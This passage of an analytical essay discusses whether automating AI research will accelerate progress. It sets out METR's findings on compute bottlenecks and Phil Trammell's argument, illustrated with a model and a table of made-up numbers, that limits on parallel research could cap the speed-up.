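Tadepalli's point about incentives is convincing, but we can't infer from an incentive how much compute Anthropic added. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between the experiments and the ideas. Extra experiments may have become worth paying for only because AI produced more ideas to test, and those ideas would have been of little use without the experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the study. Chan and colleagues list compute bottlenecks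 among the things that could dampen an acceleration, though they expect at least some speed-up.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Even a company with plenty of computing power for both researchers and experiments might not be able to use all of it at once. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, makes this argument about research of every kind in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In most industries, a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have. Trammell argues that adding researchers helps only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

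Trammell imagines a robot factory that wants to build each robot faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds. An accurate simulator of the assembly line would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for using them together:

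$$\text{effective research}=\min(\text{research inputs},\ \text{parallelization technology})$$

AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. Experiments contain sequential steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from the results and agree on what to try next. AI agents should find some of this easier than people do, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together.

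Having identical colleagues is also a disadvantage, because copies of the same model tend to share biases and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Developers could train the copies differently to make the team more varied, but Trammell considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

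Trammell shows that trying every possible model at once and keeping the best can't remove the need for coordination. Even if each weight had only two possible values, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2<sup>10,000,000,000,000</sup> possible settings. Recording them all with today's storage would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. No realistic growth in parallel hardware can make up for not using earlier results to guide the search.

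Trammell's three cases assume that AI can do all of AI research. Better methods would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better methods. In standard economic models, this loop accelerates if methods have historically improved faster than research effort has grown. With Trammell's limit on working in parallel, that condition is no longer enough to make the loop accelerate.

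To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the first doubling in the quality of AI methods takes a year. Each doubling makes further improvements twice as hard to find, but it also triples the supply of AI research effort, because the new models are both cheaper to run and better at research.

| Case | Growth in parallelization technology per doubling | Time for second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
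|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It keeps up with research inputs | 3 times | 8 months | 2.9 years |
| 2. It grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the frontier | 2.5 times | 9.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 3. It only sustains ordinary growth | 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |

In the first case, the technology for working together never limits the researchers, so the standard result applies and each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Progress also accelerates in the second case, but more slowly. In the third, better coordination only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Automating research may have raised the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating, however many more AI researchers the company can run.

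Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right, but he still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion in technology. AI researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous, and a more capable researcher may need fewer colleagues and experiments. His argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that treat a million copies of a model as a million times the research effort. METR's study can't settle the matter either, since a limit that doesn't slow Anthropic today could slow it once it has many more AI researchers.

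He proposes an experiment that could measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and record how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. At some team size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. The researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether that size changes. Keeping the problem and the time fixed would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

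Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs show that such an experiment is practical, but the published result doesn't show how a team half or twice the size would have done. NanoGPT would also be a favourable test for large teams, since its experiments take minutes and give a clear score. Testing ideas that work only in large models would require much more expensive experiments, which few organisations besides the leading AI companies could afford.
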